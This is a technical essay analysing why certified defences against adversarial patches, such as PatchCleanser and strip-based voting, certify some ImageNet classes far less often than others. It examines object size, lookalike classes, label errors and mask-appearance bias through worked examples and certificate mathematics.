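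PatchCleanser's size curve pools images from all classes, so it mixes the effect of size within a class with differences between classes. The curve would rise even if size had no effect within any class, as long as the classes with large objects were easier for some other reason. It also plots certified accuracy, which counts ordinary errors as failures. The pasting experiment suggests that small objects lower clean accuracy before any mask is applied, and the masks then lower the certification rate as well.

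### Comparing two classes at equal sizes

Size standardisation is a simple way to remove the effect of size from a comparison. It sorts each class's pictures into size bands, computes certified accuracy in each band, and averages the bands with the same weights for every class. If $A_{c,b}$ is the certified accuracy of class $c$ in band $b$, and the weights $w_b$ add up to 1, the standardised figure is

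$$A_c^{\text{std}} = \sum_b w_b\, A_{c,b}.$$

Here is an invented example with 100 test pictures each of spoons and buses.

| Share of the picture that the object fills | Spoons: certified / pictures | Buses: certified / pictures | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 12 / 60 (20%) | 3 / 10 (30%) | 35% |
| 10% to 40% | 18 / 30 (60%) | 21 / 30 (70%) | 30% |
| Over 40% | 9 / 10 (90%) | 54 / 60 (90%) | 35% |
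| Plain certified accuracy | 39% | 78% | |
| Standardised certified accuracy | 56.5% | 63% | |

The common weights are the shares of all 200 pictures that fall into each size band. Spoons trail buses by 39 points in the unadjusted figures, but by 6.5 points once the figures are standardised for size. The other 32.5 points arise because most of the spoons are small and most of the buses are large. Photographing the spoons from closer up might close much of that gap, but the remaining 6.5 points would need another explanation.

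ImageNet has too few pictures per class to standardise by size well. Even in the example, the 30% for small buses comes from 10 pictures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 60%. With 50 pictures per class, many size bands would contain only two or three. Some pairs of classes, such as spider webs and swimming trunks, don't overlap in size at all, so weighting can't show how the network would do on one class at the other's size. Standardisation also doesn't correct the faults of the measure, so thin objects would still look weaker than compact ones in the same band.

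*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* adjusts for object size before comparing classes by other properties, even though it found only a weak correlation between size and accuracy. The same adjustment would be more worthwhile for certified accuracy, because there is a direct reason to expect size to affect it.

### Visible area and recognition

Studies of partial occlusion, in which something hides part of an object, show that accuracy depends on more than how much of the object stays visible. This makes the size argument much more complicated.

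The clearest comparison comes from *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), which tested CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with text. The researchers took pictures of 18 kinds of military vehicle and hid equal shares of them under different patterns. With about 80% of the picture hidden, one model lost 21.6 percentage points of accuracy when the pattern was six vertical bars, but 60.2 points when it was fine streaks imitating rain. Each test ran only once, with about 30 test pictures per class, but the gap of nearly 40 points is too large for these limits to explain.

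Other studies support this. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026), CLIP's top prediction fails once scattered fragments cover more than 30% of the scene. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested networks on 23 object classes with real obstructions. The best networks came fairly close to human accuracy overall, but did much worse than people when an object was visible only through gaps in a fence or leaves. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) hid parts of cars and found that vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than plain grey shapes of the same area.

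PatchCleanser's masks are solid and plain, the milder kind of obstruction in these studies. However, the studies measure accuracy for a typical placement of the obstruction, but a certificate depends on the worst one, so their results may not carry over to certification when masks cover a large part of an object. Six vertical bars also leave a strip of nearly every part of a tank in view, while a square mask hides one part entirely. Traffic signs fill most of the frame, yet Saxena and colleagues found that nearly all of them lost their certificates because masks covered the central symbol.

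*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tested the closest match to a PatchCleanser mask, a single black rectangle placed over part of each object. Accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as the rectangle grew to 40% of the object's bounding box, then dropped sharply beyond 50%. The task was to estimate which way the object was facing, so the threshold may differ for classification. If classification accuracy follows a similar curve, certified accuracy would rise steeply over some range of object sizes and then flatten out.

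### Larger patches

With the number of masks fixed at 36, a larger patch requires larger masks. The table shows PatchCleanser's certified accuracy for three patch sizes and what the masks can hide at each size. The mask widths come from Xiang and colleagues' formula, and the other sizes are calculated from those widths.

| Patch width | Mask width | Square objects that one mask always hides | Most of the picture that two masks can hide | Objects that could lose half their area | Certified accuracy |
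|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 64 pixels | up to 32 pixels wide | 16% | up to 33% of the picture | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 90 pixels | up to 64 pixels wide | 32% | up to 65% of the picture | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 130 pixels | up to 112 pixels wide | 65% | any size | 20.5% |

The column on losing half the area gives upper limits, since the masks also have to fall in the right places. As the patch grows, larger objects can lose half their area. With a 32-pixel patch, an object that fills half the picture can never lose that much. With a 64-pixel patch it can, and with a 112-pixel patch even an object that fills the whole picture can.

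Classes of medium-sized objects should therefore lose the most certificates when the patch grows from 32 to 64 pixels. Classes of very small objects probably have few certificates even at 32 pixels, and the largest objects still have more than half their area visible at 64. This is an inference from the geometry and from the 50% threshold in the orientation experiment, and no results by class have been published for the larger patches to test it. Some large objects will also lose their certificates at smaller patch sizes than their area suggests, if the label depends on a small part of them.

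A lack of training on large masks is probably not the main reason for the drop, because the occlusion training used 128-pixel squares, which were almost as wide as the masks for the 112-pixel patch.

The certificate depends on the masks, not on the patch an attacker uses. A defender who prepares for a 64-pixel patch gets a certified accuracy of 46.1% even if every real patch is 32 pixels wide. Xiang and colleagues tested overestimates of patch size and found that clean accuracy barely changed while certified accuracy gradually fell. If the inference about medium-sized objects is right, their classes would account for most of that loss.

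## Distinguishing details, similar classes and the effect of the mask itself

Two objects of the same size can lose very different amounts of evidence under the same masks. An image classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Let $s_j$ be the score of label $j$, and $y$ the true label. The smallest lead that the true label has under any pair of masks is

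$$g(x) = \min_{m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}} \Big[ s_y(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) - \max_{j \neq y}\, s_j(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) \Big]$$

and double masking certifies a picture exactly when $g(x)$ is positive (ties aside). The lead can vanish because the masks hide the detail that the true label's score mostly depends on. It can also vanish because a similar class was close behind before any masking, or because the black squares themselves raise the score of a wrong label.

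### Details concentrated in one place

Traffic signs are useful for studying small distinguishing details, because the sign fills most of the frame and object size hardly varies. Saxena and colleagues trained their small network on 26,640 pictures from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and tested it on 2,000 others. The pictures were 32 pixels wide. The patch was 5 pixels wide and covered 2.4% of the picture, while each mask was 9 pixels wide and covered 8%.

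Each of the four central masks raised this network's error to 50% or more, while masks at the border raised it only slightly. If the masks start where Xiang and colleagues' formula puts them, the central four all lie within a square of 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. All the masks have the same colour and area, so the difference must come mostly from what they hide, which at the centre is the digits or the pictogram. The comparison is imperfect because many signs have black symbols, and a black square may resemble a symbol to the network when it is in the middle of a sign but not when it is at the edge.

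The speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80, none of which got a certificate, share the red ring and the final zero and differ only in the first digit. At least one of the four central masks appears in 138 of the 666 pairs, so a sign that the network can't classify without its centre fails about a fifth of the checks.

Speed-limit signs can't account for all of the errors caused by central masks, because they make up 33% of the test pictures and the overall error is 50% to 59%. If both figures come from the same 2,000 pictures, a central mask must also have caused errors on at least 26% to 39% of the other signs, even if it caused an error on every speed-limit sign. Warning signs are likely candidates, since they share a red triangle and differ in the pictogram.

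A better ordinary classifier barely helped certification. Saxena and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using 128-pixel-wide images. It labelled 99.2% of the signs correctly without masks, but PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of them. Training on masked signs raised this to 60.0%, so the normally trained network must have failed to use evidence that was still visible. But certifying only the other signs could give a rate of up to 67%, so we can't tell from the 60.0% whether any speed-limit sign was certified.

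Rapeseed, one of the ImageNet classes with 100% certified accuracy, is probably the opposite case. A typical picture shows a field of yellow flowers, and two masks hide at most 16% of it, which leaves plenty of identical flowers in view. The blotched coat of the African hunting dog, another 100% class, also repeats over the whole body. This is an inference from what the classes look like, because nobody has published errors by mask position for either one. If it is right, the errors should be low wherever the mask falls.

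Results on unmasked pictures give this some weak support. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and marked those that show five or more objects of the same class. The four networks without language training were 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate on these pictures than on single-label pictures in general. The team also marked 284 single-label pictures whose label depends on reading visible text. Accuracy on these was lower for two of the four networks and higher for the other two, but a mask over the text would presumably reduce it for all four.

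The detail that distinguishes two classes can also lie outside the object. Volkov and colleagues describe two pictures of white cream on skin. In one, a beach and a bikini suggest sunscreen, and in the other, stripes on the face and a festival in the background suggest body paint. A mask could remove the evidence for either label while leaving most of the cream visible, and a bounding box around the cream would not reveal this risk.

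### Classes that look alike

Appenzeller, one of the two classes at 4%, has three close relatives among the ImageNet classes, the Greater Swiss Mountain dog, the Bernese mountain dog and the EntleBucher. All four breeds have black, white and rust-coloured coats, and only the Bernese has long hair. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which sorts networks' mistakes into types, puts them in the same group of 15 large dogs. An Appenzeller differs from a Greater Swiss Mountain dog mainly in being smaller and carrying its tail curled over its back. Photographs often give little indication of a dog's size, and the tail is easy to hide.

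A similar class that scores almost as high as the true one lowers the certification rate even if the network labels every unmasked picture correctly. Suppose that the worst pair of masks reduces the true label's lead in the network's scores by 1 point in each of two pictures. A hamster picture with a 3-point lead would still be certified, but an Appenzeller picture with a 0.5-point lead would not.

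Similarity also makes small details matter more. A network can use almost any part of the animal to tell a dog from a bus, but it may need the tail to tell an Appenzeller from a Greater Swiss Mountain dog. The speed-limit signs also combine both problems, since the first digit is decisive only because the signs are otherwise identical. Concentrated details and similar classes can therefore both be part of the explanation in some pictures. The African hunting dog has no such close lookalike in ImageNet, which may be why two dogs of roughly similar size are at opposite ends of the list.

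Many pictures in the other class at 4%, screen, also fit ImageNet's monitor class. The full name of the screen class includes "CRT screen", the old type of display with a glass tube. Volkov and colleagues show a picture originally labelled CRT screen, to which their annotators added monitor, computer keyboard and website as valid labels. A network that classifies this picture as "monitor" is correct, but the certificate check counts the answer as an error.

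Some pairs of classes are even more similar. Volkov and colleagues treat laptop and notebook, shore and lakeside, and swimsuit and maillot as near-synonyms, and accept either name when they score a network. Some classes include others, as tub includes bathtub, and some are parts of others, as a space bar is part of a keyboard. PatchCleanser's check uses the original labels, where these are all separate classes and only one answer is correct.

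### How much of the 4% has to do with patches

If two classes contain indistinguishable pictures, no network can average more than 50% accuracy over the two. A network can reach 50% by always giving the same one of the two names. One class then has a clean accuracy of 100% and the other 0%, a difference unrelated to patches. A network can also reach 50% by using trivial cues to choose between the names. Both classes then have a clean accuracy of about 50% but hardly any certificates, because the network favours one name by so little that some pair of masks will reverse its choice.

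The full list of class results would distinguish these cases. If the network consistently predicts "monitor" over "screen", monitor should have a much higher certified accuracy than screen. If its predictions switch between the two, both should have low certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues name only a few classes, so we can't tell from their text which of these happened.

Clean accuracy for the two weak classes would also help. In a class with 4% certified accuracy, 48 of the 50 test pictures have no certificate. Ordinary errors make up most of those 48 only if the network's clean accuracy on the class is below 52%. At a clean accuracy of 40%, 30 pictures would be ordinary errors and 18 would be classified correctly but fail certification because of the masks. At 80%, the numbers would be 10 and 38. Running the defended network on the 50 unattacked pictures of each class would measure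 clean accuracy with much less computation than certifying them.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original validation labels are incorrect. By their counts, 5.5% of pictures have a single valid label that differs from the original, 2.8% have several valid labels that don't include the original, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class. Even if all of these pictures failed the certificate check, they would account for less than a third of the 37.9% of pictures that PatchCleanser could not certify.

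Not all of the mislabelled pictures will fail, either. Networks learn from training pictures that people labelled by the same procedure, and they pick up some of the same mistakes. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, agreed with the original labels on 91.33% of the pictures that show at least one ImageNet object. Its accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures is too low to explain this total, so it must have given the original, wrong label on at least a third of the mislabelled ones.

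Label errors are spread unevenly across classes, so the average error rate is a poor guide to any single class. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of ImageNet and several test sets derived from it, reports that 11.1% of pictures in ImageNet as a whole lack a correct label, compared with 6.5% in a subset of 200 classes. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), in which ecologists checked the 269 classes of wild animals, judged 11.5% of them unclearly defined and found that 11.9% overlap with others. In an extreme example from Volkov and colleagues, the class tiger cat contains tabby cats, oncillas (a small South American wild cat) and tigers.

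None of these studies gives an error rate for Appenzeller. The ecologists did not check domestic dogs. Volkov and colleagues' annotators included dog enthusiasts, but the researchers describe the team as non-experts who may miss fine distinctions between species. A specialist would probably have to check how many of the 50 labels are right, because the breeds are so similar.

Weakly certified classes may also contain more label errors than other classes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that networks tend to get wrong. In an earlier relabelling, raters had rejected every proposed label for 39% of the ImageNet pictures in that collection, compared with 6% for the whole validation set. Selecting pictures that networks get wrong had therefore also selected more pictures with bad labels. But the paper found no measurable increase in ImageNet-A, another collection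 of difficult pictures, so the effect depends on how the pictures are selected. Failing a certificate check is a different kind of failure, because a mask can cause it even when the picture's label is correct.

Pictures with several valid labels are more common than pictures with wrong ones, and masks make them a particular problem. Volkov and colleagues report that a third of the validation pictures show objects from more than one class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes an earlier relabelling of 625 classes that put the share at roughly 40%. Part of the difference may come from changes in the guidelines, but classes surely differ in how often their objects appear alone. For example, an orchid is usually the only object in the picture, whereas a screen tends to appear with a keyboard and a desk.

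If a mask covers the labelled object in such a picture, the network may correctly name another one. Networks do this often enough without masks. In the pictures with several labels, the four networks without language training named the object with the largest box in 56% to 59% of cases, and the one with the second-largest in 30% to 33%. Covering the largest object should shift the balance further. The result is a lost certificate, although an observer would hardly call the new answer wrong. (A top-k certificate, which only requires the true label to be among the first few answers, would tolerate some of these changes.)

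Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* that for some classes, the training pictures differ in kind from the validation pictures. A network would then learn one meaning of the label and be tested on another. This would lower clean accuracy, and no defence against patches could fix it.

My best reading of all this would be easy to overstate, so it is worth putting numbers on what remains open.

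At the average rate of 12%, about 6 of a class's 50 pictures would have wrong labels, which leaves 42 of the 48 missing certificates unexplained. Wrong labels could explain half of the missing certificates only if 24 of the 50 pictures were mislabeled, four times the average. That is possible for a class with a confused definition, but similar classes and ordinary masking failures seem more likely to explain most of the gap.

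### The mask as a visible shape

PatchCleanser's masks turn pixels black, and a black square is itself something a network can recognise. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term missingness bias for errors caused by the look of a blanked-out region rather than the loss of what was there. They divided 10,000 ImageNet pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the squares. With half of them black, a ResNet-50 gave a few unrelated labels far too often, including maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid with random black squares somewhat resembles.

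The ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant regions first, so lost content can't have been the main cause. They also tested a small Vision Transformer and deleted the covered blocks from its input, which left no black area. Its predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes, and when one changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. Blacking out the pixels caused more bias in the Vision Transformer than deleting the blocks, but still much less than in the ResNet.

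*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) presents a comparable method for convolutional networks, which can't simply skip part of an image. The method, called layer masking, reapplies the mask at every layer of the network. It also fills a narrow strip just inside the mask's border with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the border doesn't activate the network's edge detectors.

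Their results show how misleading black squares can be. They averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts of masking, from none of the picture to all of it. The average was 18.1% when they blacked out small squares at random and 34.0% when they started with the most important squares, even though this removes the useful evidence sooner. They explain that the important squares tend to lie together and form one solid area, which looks much less like a maze than scattered squares do. With layer masking, the average was lower when they started with the most important squares (48.4%) than when they masked squares at random (57.7%), as expected.

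The average effect is probably much smaller for PatchCleanser's main network. Its masks are one or two solid squares of 64 pixels, and Jain and colleagues, who tried squares of up to 56 pixels, found less bias with very large ones. The network is also a Vision Transformer whose occlusion training included many pictures with black squares, and Jain and colleagues found that similar training removed much of the bias in a ResNet. But a certificate depends on the worst of 666 mask pairs, so a bias that is negligible on average could still matter for a class that is easily confused with another.

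When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out whole objects along their outlines, their ResNet-50 often mistook a prairie grouse, a brown bird, for a black grouse. It also mistook the brightly coloured bee eater for a kite or a vulture. In both cases the wrong label belongs to a related class with darker plumage, so the colour of the mask had become evidence for that class. Layer masking did better on these classes.

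The mask's outline helped the network recognise sunglasses and obelisks. A black area in the shape of sunglasses is strong evidence for sunglasses, even if none of the original pixels remain. To measure the outline's effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner of the picture. The broken mask has the same colour and area as the original but no recognisable outline. They compared accuracy under both masks for each masking method, and accuracy with layer masking depended least on the outline.

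PatchCleanser's masks are always square, so they can't reveal an object's outline, but their colour can still favour a similar class whose objects are darker. Their shape may also matter. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that a network might associate rectangles with classes such as box or crate, and a dark rectangle also looks a lot like a switched-off display. A mask might therefore raise the scores of screen, monitor and television together, which could help or hurt the true label. This is speculation, since nobody has reported which wrong labels PatchCleanser's network gives for screens.

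Xiang and colleagues briefly discuss masks that change the meaning of a picture in unusual tasks, such as recognising masks, and suggest using coloured masks with further training. The proof would still hold, because any fixed filling makes the clean and patched pictures identical once a mask covers the patch. But changing the colour alone may not help much. Jain and colleagues obtained very similar results with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture and random colours for each pixel. Balasubramanian and Feizi found grey somewhat better than black (24.0% against 18.1% in the test with random squares). A network trained on pictures with grey areas worked well with grey masks, but still relied on the outline for classes such as sunglasses and megalith.

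### Telling the causes apart in one class

A test on a single class, such as Appenzeller, could separate these causes. It would use only pictures that the network labels correctly without masks, which excludes ordinary errors and most mislabeled pictures. It would then rerun the certificate check on the pictures that failed it, changing one thing at a time.

1. Delete the covered blocks from the network's input instead of blacking them out. If the certificate returns, the look of the mask was to blame.
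2. Keep the black masks, but accept any of the four Swiss mountain dogs as the right answer. If the certificate returns, the network was confusing similar classes. This needs no new predictions, only a different way of scoring the old ones.

The combination of results points to a cause.

| | Accepting similar classes restores the certificate | Accepting similar classes does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
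| **Deleting the blocks restores it** | The mask's look favours a similar class, as with prairie grouse and black grouse | The mask's look favours an unrelated class, such as carton |
| **Deleting the blocks does not restore it** | The masks hide a detail that separates similar classes, such as a digit or a tail | The masks hide too much of the evidence for any of these classes |

When deleting the blocks doesn't help, mapping where the failing masks fall on the dog would show whether the missing evidence is concentrated in one place. If most failures occur when a mask covers the tail, the tail is the deciding detail. If they occur all over the body, the lead was probably small everywhere.

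For a Vision Transformer with 16-pixel blocks, a 64-pixel mask usually cuts through blocks at its edges, so deleting every block it touches removes a square 80 pixels wide. The black masks in the comparison should also be 80 pixels wide, or deletion will seem less helpful than it is. A convolutional network would need layer masking instead, which can follow the mask exactly. Filling the gap with realistic generated content is a poor alternative because a generator may redraw the part that the mask was supposed to remove, as Balasubramanian and Feizi point out.

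One picture can also fail at different pairs for different reasons. A black square might look like a carton at one position and hide the tail at another, and then neither change alone would restore the certificate. Counting failing pairs as well as pictures would reveal this. The 50 validation pictures are too few to estimate the shares precisely. If 28 pictures failed the check and 14 of them fell into one cell of the table, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be 33% to 67%.

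Speed-limit signs and prairie grouse could serve as checks on the test. For the signs, accepting any speed limit as correct should restore many certificates, and changing the mask's appearance should restore few. For the grouse, a normally trained ResNet-50 should regain certificates under layer masking. If the test gave other results for these two classes, its result for Appenzeller would be weak evidence.

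## Other certificates and the classes they are likely to fail on

Double masking certifies a picture only if the prediction is right under every pair of masks. Voting-based certificates, the main alternative, allow many wrong predictions as long as the true class leads by enough votes, so the classes at risk are partly different. The papers on these methods mainly report averages over whole test sets, so most consequences for particular classes have to be worked out from the mathematics of each certificate.

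### Votes from strips

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) classifies a picture many times, each time from one vertical strip with everything else blanked out. A strip can start at any pixel column and wraps around from the right edge to the left, so a picture 224 pixels wide has 224 strips. Each classification counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. Randomized smoothing, an older method, estimates the vote shares by classifying a sample of random variations of the picture. With only 224 strips, the defender can count every vote, so the certificate holds with certainty rather than with high probability.

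A patch of width $m$ touches exactly $\Delta = m + s - 1$ strips of width $s$. In the worst case, the attacker takes $\Delta$ votes from the true class and gives them all to one rival, which changes the lead by $2\Delta$. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$ on the clean picture, the true class $y$ keeps its win under every patch if

$$n_y \;\ge\; \max_{c \neq y}\big[\, n_c + \mathbf{1}_{y > c} \,\big] + 2\Delta .$$

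The term $\mathbf{1}_{y>c}$ is 1 when the true class has a higher number in the class list than its rival, and 0 otherwise. It accounts for ties, which the classifier resolves in favour of the lower-numbered class. A class therefore needs one more vote against rivals listed before it than against those listed after it.

With strips 19 pixels wide and a 32-pixel patch, $\Delta$ is 50, so the true class needs a lead of 100 votes over a higher-numbered rival and 101 over a lower-numbered one. If all the votes go to these two classes, that means 162 or 163 of the 224. The difference only matters for pictures right at the limit, but with a 94-pixel patch it rules out certificates for every class except the lowest-numbered one, which in ImageNet's usual numbering is the tench, a freshwater fish. The required lead is then 224, so all strips must agree, and any other class would need 225 votes.

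At 96 pixels the required lead is 228, more than the total number of votes, so no picture of any class can be certified. Double masking has no such cut-off at this size, and PatchCleanser still certified 20.5% of pictures against a 112-pixel patch.

Narrow objects are harder to certify because they appear in fewer strips. An object 45 pixels wide appears in 45 + 19 − 1 = 63 strips. Even if all 63 vote for the right label and the remaining votes are scattered, the lead is far below the 100 needed. At least 37 of the strips that show only background would also have to vote for the true class. To be certified without votes from background strips, an object has to be about $2m + s - 1$ pixels wide, which is 82 pixels here, or 37% of the picture's width. The real minimum is higher, since the outermost strips contain only a single column of the object's pixels.

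An object's height doesn't affect this count, because every strip runs from the top of the image to the bottom. An obelisk 45 pixels wide and 180 tall appears in 63 strips, as many as a 45-pixel ball, while a snake 180 pixels wide and 45 tall appears in 198. With horizontal strips, the obelisk would appear in more strips than the snake. Height does affect how much of the object each strip shows, and therefore how often the strip's vote is right.

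Certified accuracy depends on more than the number of strips that contain part of the object. Levine and Feizi tried horizontal strips on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and certified 45.3% of the validation pictures against a 5-pixel patch, compared with 53.2% for vertical strips. Digits are usually taller than they are wide, so more horizontal strips than vertical ones contain ink, but a horizontal slice of a digit is presumably harder to read.

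### A better network for the strips

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified only 13.9% of test pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture, and their clean accuracy was 44.6%. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the voting scheme and replaced the convolutional network with a Vision Transformer. The transformer receives only the blocks that contain part of the strip, so it doesn't have to process a picture that is more than nine-tenths black. Their certificate requires a lead of strictly more than $2\Delta$ over every rival, which removes the small advantage of low-numbered classes.

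With 19-pixel strips and a patch covering 2% of the image, the largest Vision Transformer tested reached 38.3% certified accuracy and 69.3% clean accuracy. A ResNet-50 reached 18.3% and 51.5% under the same conditions. Both models needed the same lead in votes, so the gain must come from more accurate votes. The Vision Transformer's certification rate was 55%, well below PatchCleanser's 74%.

Salman and colleagues also widened the strips to 37 pixels. Clean accuracy rose to 73.2% and certified accuracy stayed almost the same at 38.2%, but the certified accuracy of individual classes may well have changed. Wider strips are easier to recognise, but the patch now touches 68 of them, and an object needs to be about 100 pixels wide to be certified without help from the background. Classes of wide objects should therefore have gained certificates, while classes of narrow objects lost them.

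### Similar classes split the vote

A lookalike class makes a voting-based certificate harder to obtain even if it never wins the vote. Suppose 200 of the 224 strips in a picture of an Appenzeller show enough of the dog to suggest a Swiss mountain dog. If 120 vote for Appenzeller and 80 for Greater Swiss Mountain dog, the label is right, but the lead of 40 is too small for a certificate, which would require 151 of the 200 votes. Such a majority seems unlikely, because a strip 19 pixels wide rarely contains both the curled tail and anything to judge the dog's size by.

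The usual numbering lists the Greater Swiss Mountain dog before the Appenzeller, so Levine and Feizi's rule would certify a Greater Swiss Mountain dog at 150 votes to 50 but not an Appenzeller with the same split.

Speed-limit signs would probably do worse still. In a made-up example, the picture is 32 pixels wide, the patch is 5 pixels wide, and the strips are 4 pixels wide, the width Levine and Feizi found best for pictures of that size. A certificate then requires a lead of 16 or 17 votes out of 32. If the first digit is 8 pixels wide, 11 strips show some of it, and the other 21 look the same on signs for 30, 50 and 80. A network that labels those 21 strips "50" would classify every 50 sign correctly, with a larger lead than a certificate requires. It would misclassify every 30 and 80 sign by 21 votes to 11, even without an attack. The example shows how voting can produce a large difference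 in results between classes that differ only in a detail most strips don't show.

Results on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, give some support to the idea that lookalikes matter. Lyu, Lin and colleagues list results for both ImageNette and ImageNet against a 2% patch.

| Defence | Clean / certified, ImageNet | Certification rate | Clean / certified, ImageNette | Certification rate |
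|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's strips | 44.4% / 14.0% | 32% | 92.1% / 79.1% | 86% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% / 53.0% | 65% | 99.6% / 94.4% | 95% |

Both methods certify far more pictures when the classes are well separated, and the gain is larger for the strips. The ten classes may also have larger or better-centred objects than the average ImageNet class, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the absence of lookalikes. But object size alone seems unlikely to raise a certification rate from 32% to 86%.

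### Labels that win when evidence is missing

A strip of empty sky has to vote for some label, and its vote can favour some classes over others. Levine and Feizi therefore let a strip vote for every label whose score exceeds a threshold, which is the same for all classes, so a strip can vote for several labels or abstain. On MNIST, where many strips are completely black, this raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it made almost no difference (57.4% and 58.1%). They suggest this is because a strip of a natural photograph always contains some information.

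The average for CIFAR-10 may hide exceptions, such as an aeroplane in a clear sky, because a small object on a plain background is much like a digit on black. Abstention keeps the empty strips from voting for a rival class, but it can't supply the votes that the true class lacks. In the version by Salman and colleagues, every strip votes for exactly one label, so the empty strips can still add to a rival's count.

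Levine and Feizi's full results include an extreme case of such default votes, from tests with small square blocks instead of strips. With blocks of up to 3 by 3 pixels and no abstention, clean and certified accuracy on MNIST were both 10.8%. A classifier that gave every picture the same digit would produce this result, because all pictures of that digit would be certified and no others would. With abstention, clean accuracy was 9.76% and certified accuracy was zero. Probably no block was confident enough to vote, so all ten digits tied at zero and the tie went to the lowest-numbered class.

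Certificates are also likely to fail on narrow digits. With 2-pixel strips and a 5-pixel patch, a digit needs a lead of 12 or 13 votes out of 28 to be certified, but an upright 1 drawn 4 pixels wide appears in only 5 strips. It could be certified only if the network learned to treat an empty strip as evidence for a 1, since most other digits would have ink there. This is possible because the network also receives the strip's position in the picture.

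Randomized smoothing is usually used to certify images against small changes spread over the whole image, rather than patches, but it also affects classes unequally. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most frequent label. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues prove that smoothing shrinks decision regions, the sets of inputs that receive a given label, and that this creates differences in accuracy between classes.

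A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose one class occupies an interval of width $w$ on a line, a second class occupies the rest, and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A noisy copy of the interval's midpoint stays inside the interval with probability $2\Phi(w/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This exceeds one half only if $w$ is greater than about $1.35\,\sigma$. If the interval is narrower, the smoothed classifier assigns the second class everywhere. If it is wider, the first class keeps the middle of the interval but loses some of it at both ends.

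The proof does not apply to strips, because blanking out most of a picture isn't a random step to a nearby picture, and a strip certificate doesn't depend on the shape of a decision region around the input. The underlying problem still seems to apply, since majority votes over degraded copies favour labels that the base classifier returns when it has little information. The MNIST results with tiny blocks fit this, and so would the 50 sign. It is unknown whether this explains much of the spread between ImageNet classes.

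### Small regions and bounded evidence

Other voting methods take their votes from small square regions instead of strips, often within a single run of the network. A convolutional network with small receptive fields computes each region's score from that region's pixels alone, so a patch can only affect the scores of regions it touches. The defence must also limit how much each region can contribute, or an attacker could make one score large enough to outweigh all the others.

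*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) proposes BagCert, which rounds each region's score for each class to 0 or 1 and adds up the results for each class. On CIFAR-10, it reached 60% certified and 86% clean accuracy against a 5×5-pixel patch, and it certified 10,000 images in 43 seconds. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 22.9% against a patch covering 2% of the image.

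Metzen and Yatsura also found a better certificate for the same votes. Levine and Feizi's condition assumes that every vote a patch touches was originally for the true class. Some of those votes may already have been wrong, and the attacker gains less from changing them. For each patch position, the improved condition requires the true class's lead among the untouched regions to exceed the number of touched regions. It certified about 3 percentage points more pictures with the same network.

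This improvement should help some classes more than others. If the true class leads by 150 votes to 74 in the example with 224 strips, its lead of 76 is too small for Levine and Feizi's condition. The improved condition certifies the picture if every possible patch touches at least 13 of the wrong votes. If the wrong votes are spread evenly, each patch touches about 16 and the picture is certified. If the right votes are all next to each other in the middle, a patch there touches none of the wrong ones and the picture isn't certified. The improvement can therefore help with a field of rapeseed, but not with a single object in front of an unhelpful background.

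Using square blocks instead of strips also reduces the lead the true class needs from 45% of the votes to about 9%, because a 32-pixel patch touches only 48 × 48 = 2,304 of the 50,176 possible blocks of 17 by 17 pixels. The table shows how many strips and blocks contain part of an object, and how much of the object a pair of PatchCleanser's masks can hide.

| Object, width × height in pixels | Strips that show it (about 100 needed) | Blocks that show it (about 4,600 needed) | Most that two masks can hide |
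|---|---|---|---|
| 45 × 45 | 63 | 3,721 | all of it, in 89% of positions |
| 45 × 180 | 63 | 11,956 | 71% |
| 180 × 45 | 198 | 11,956 | 71% |
| 100 × 100 | 118 | 13,456 | 72% |

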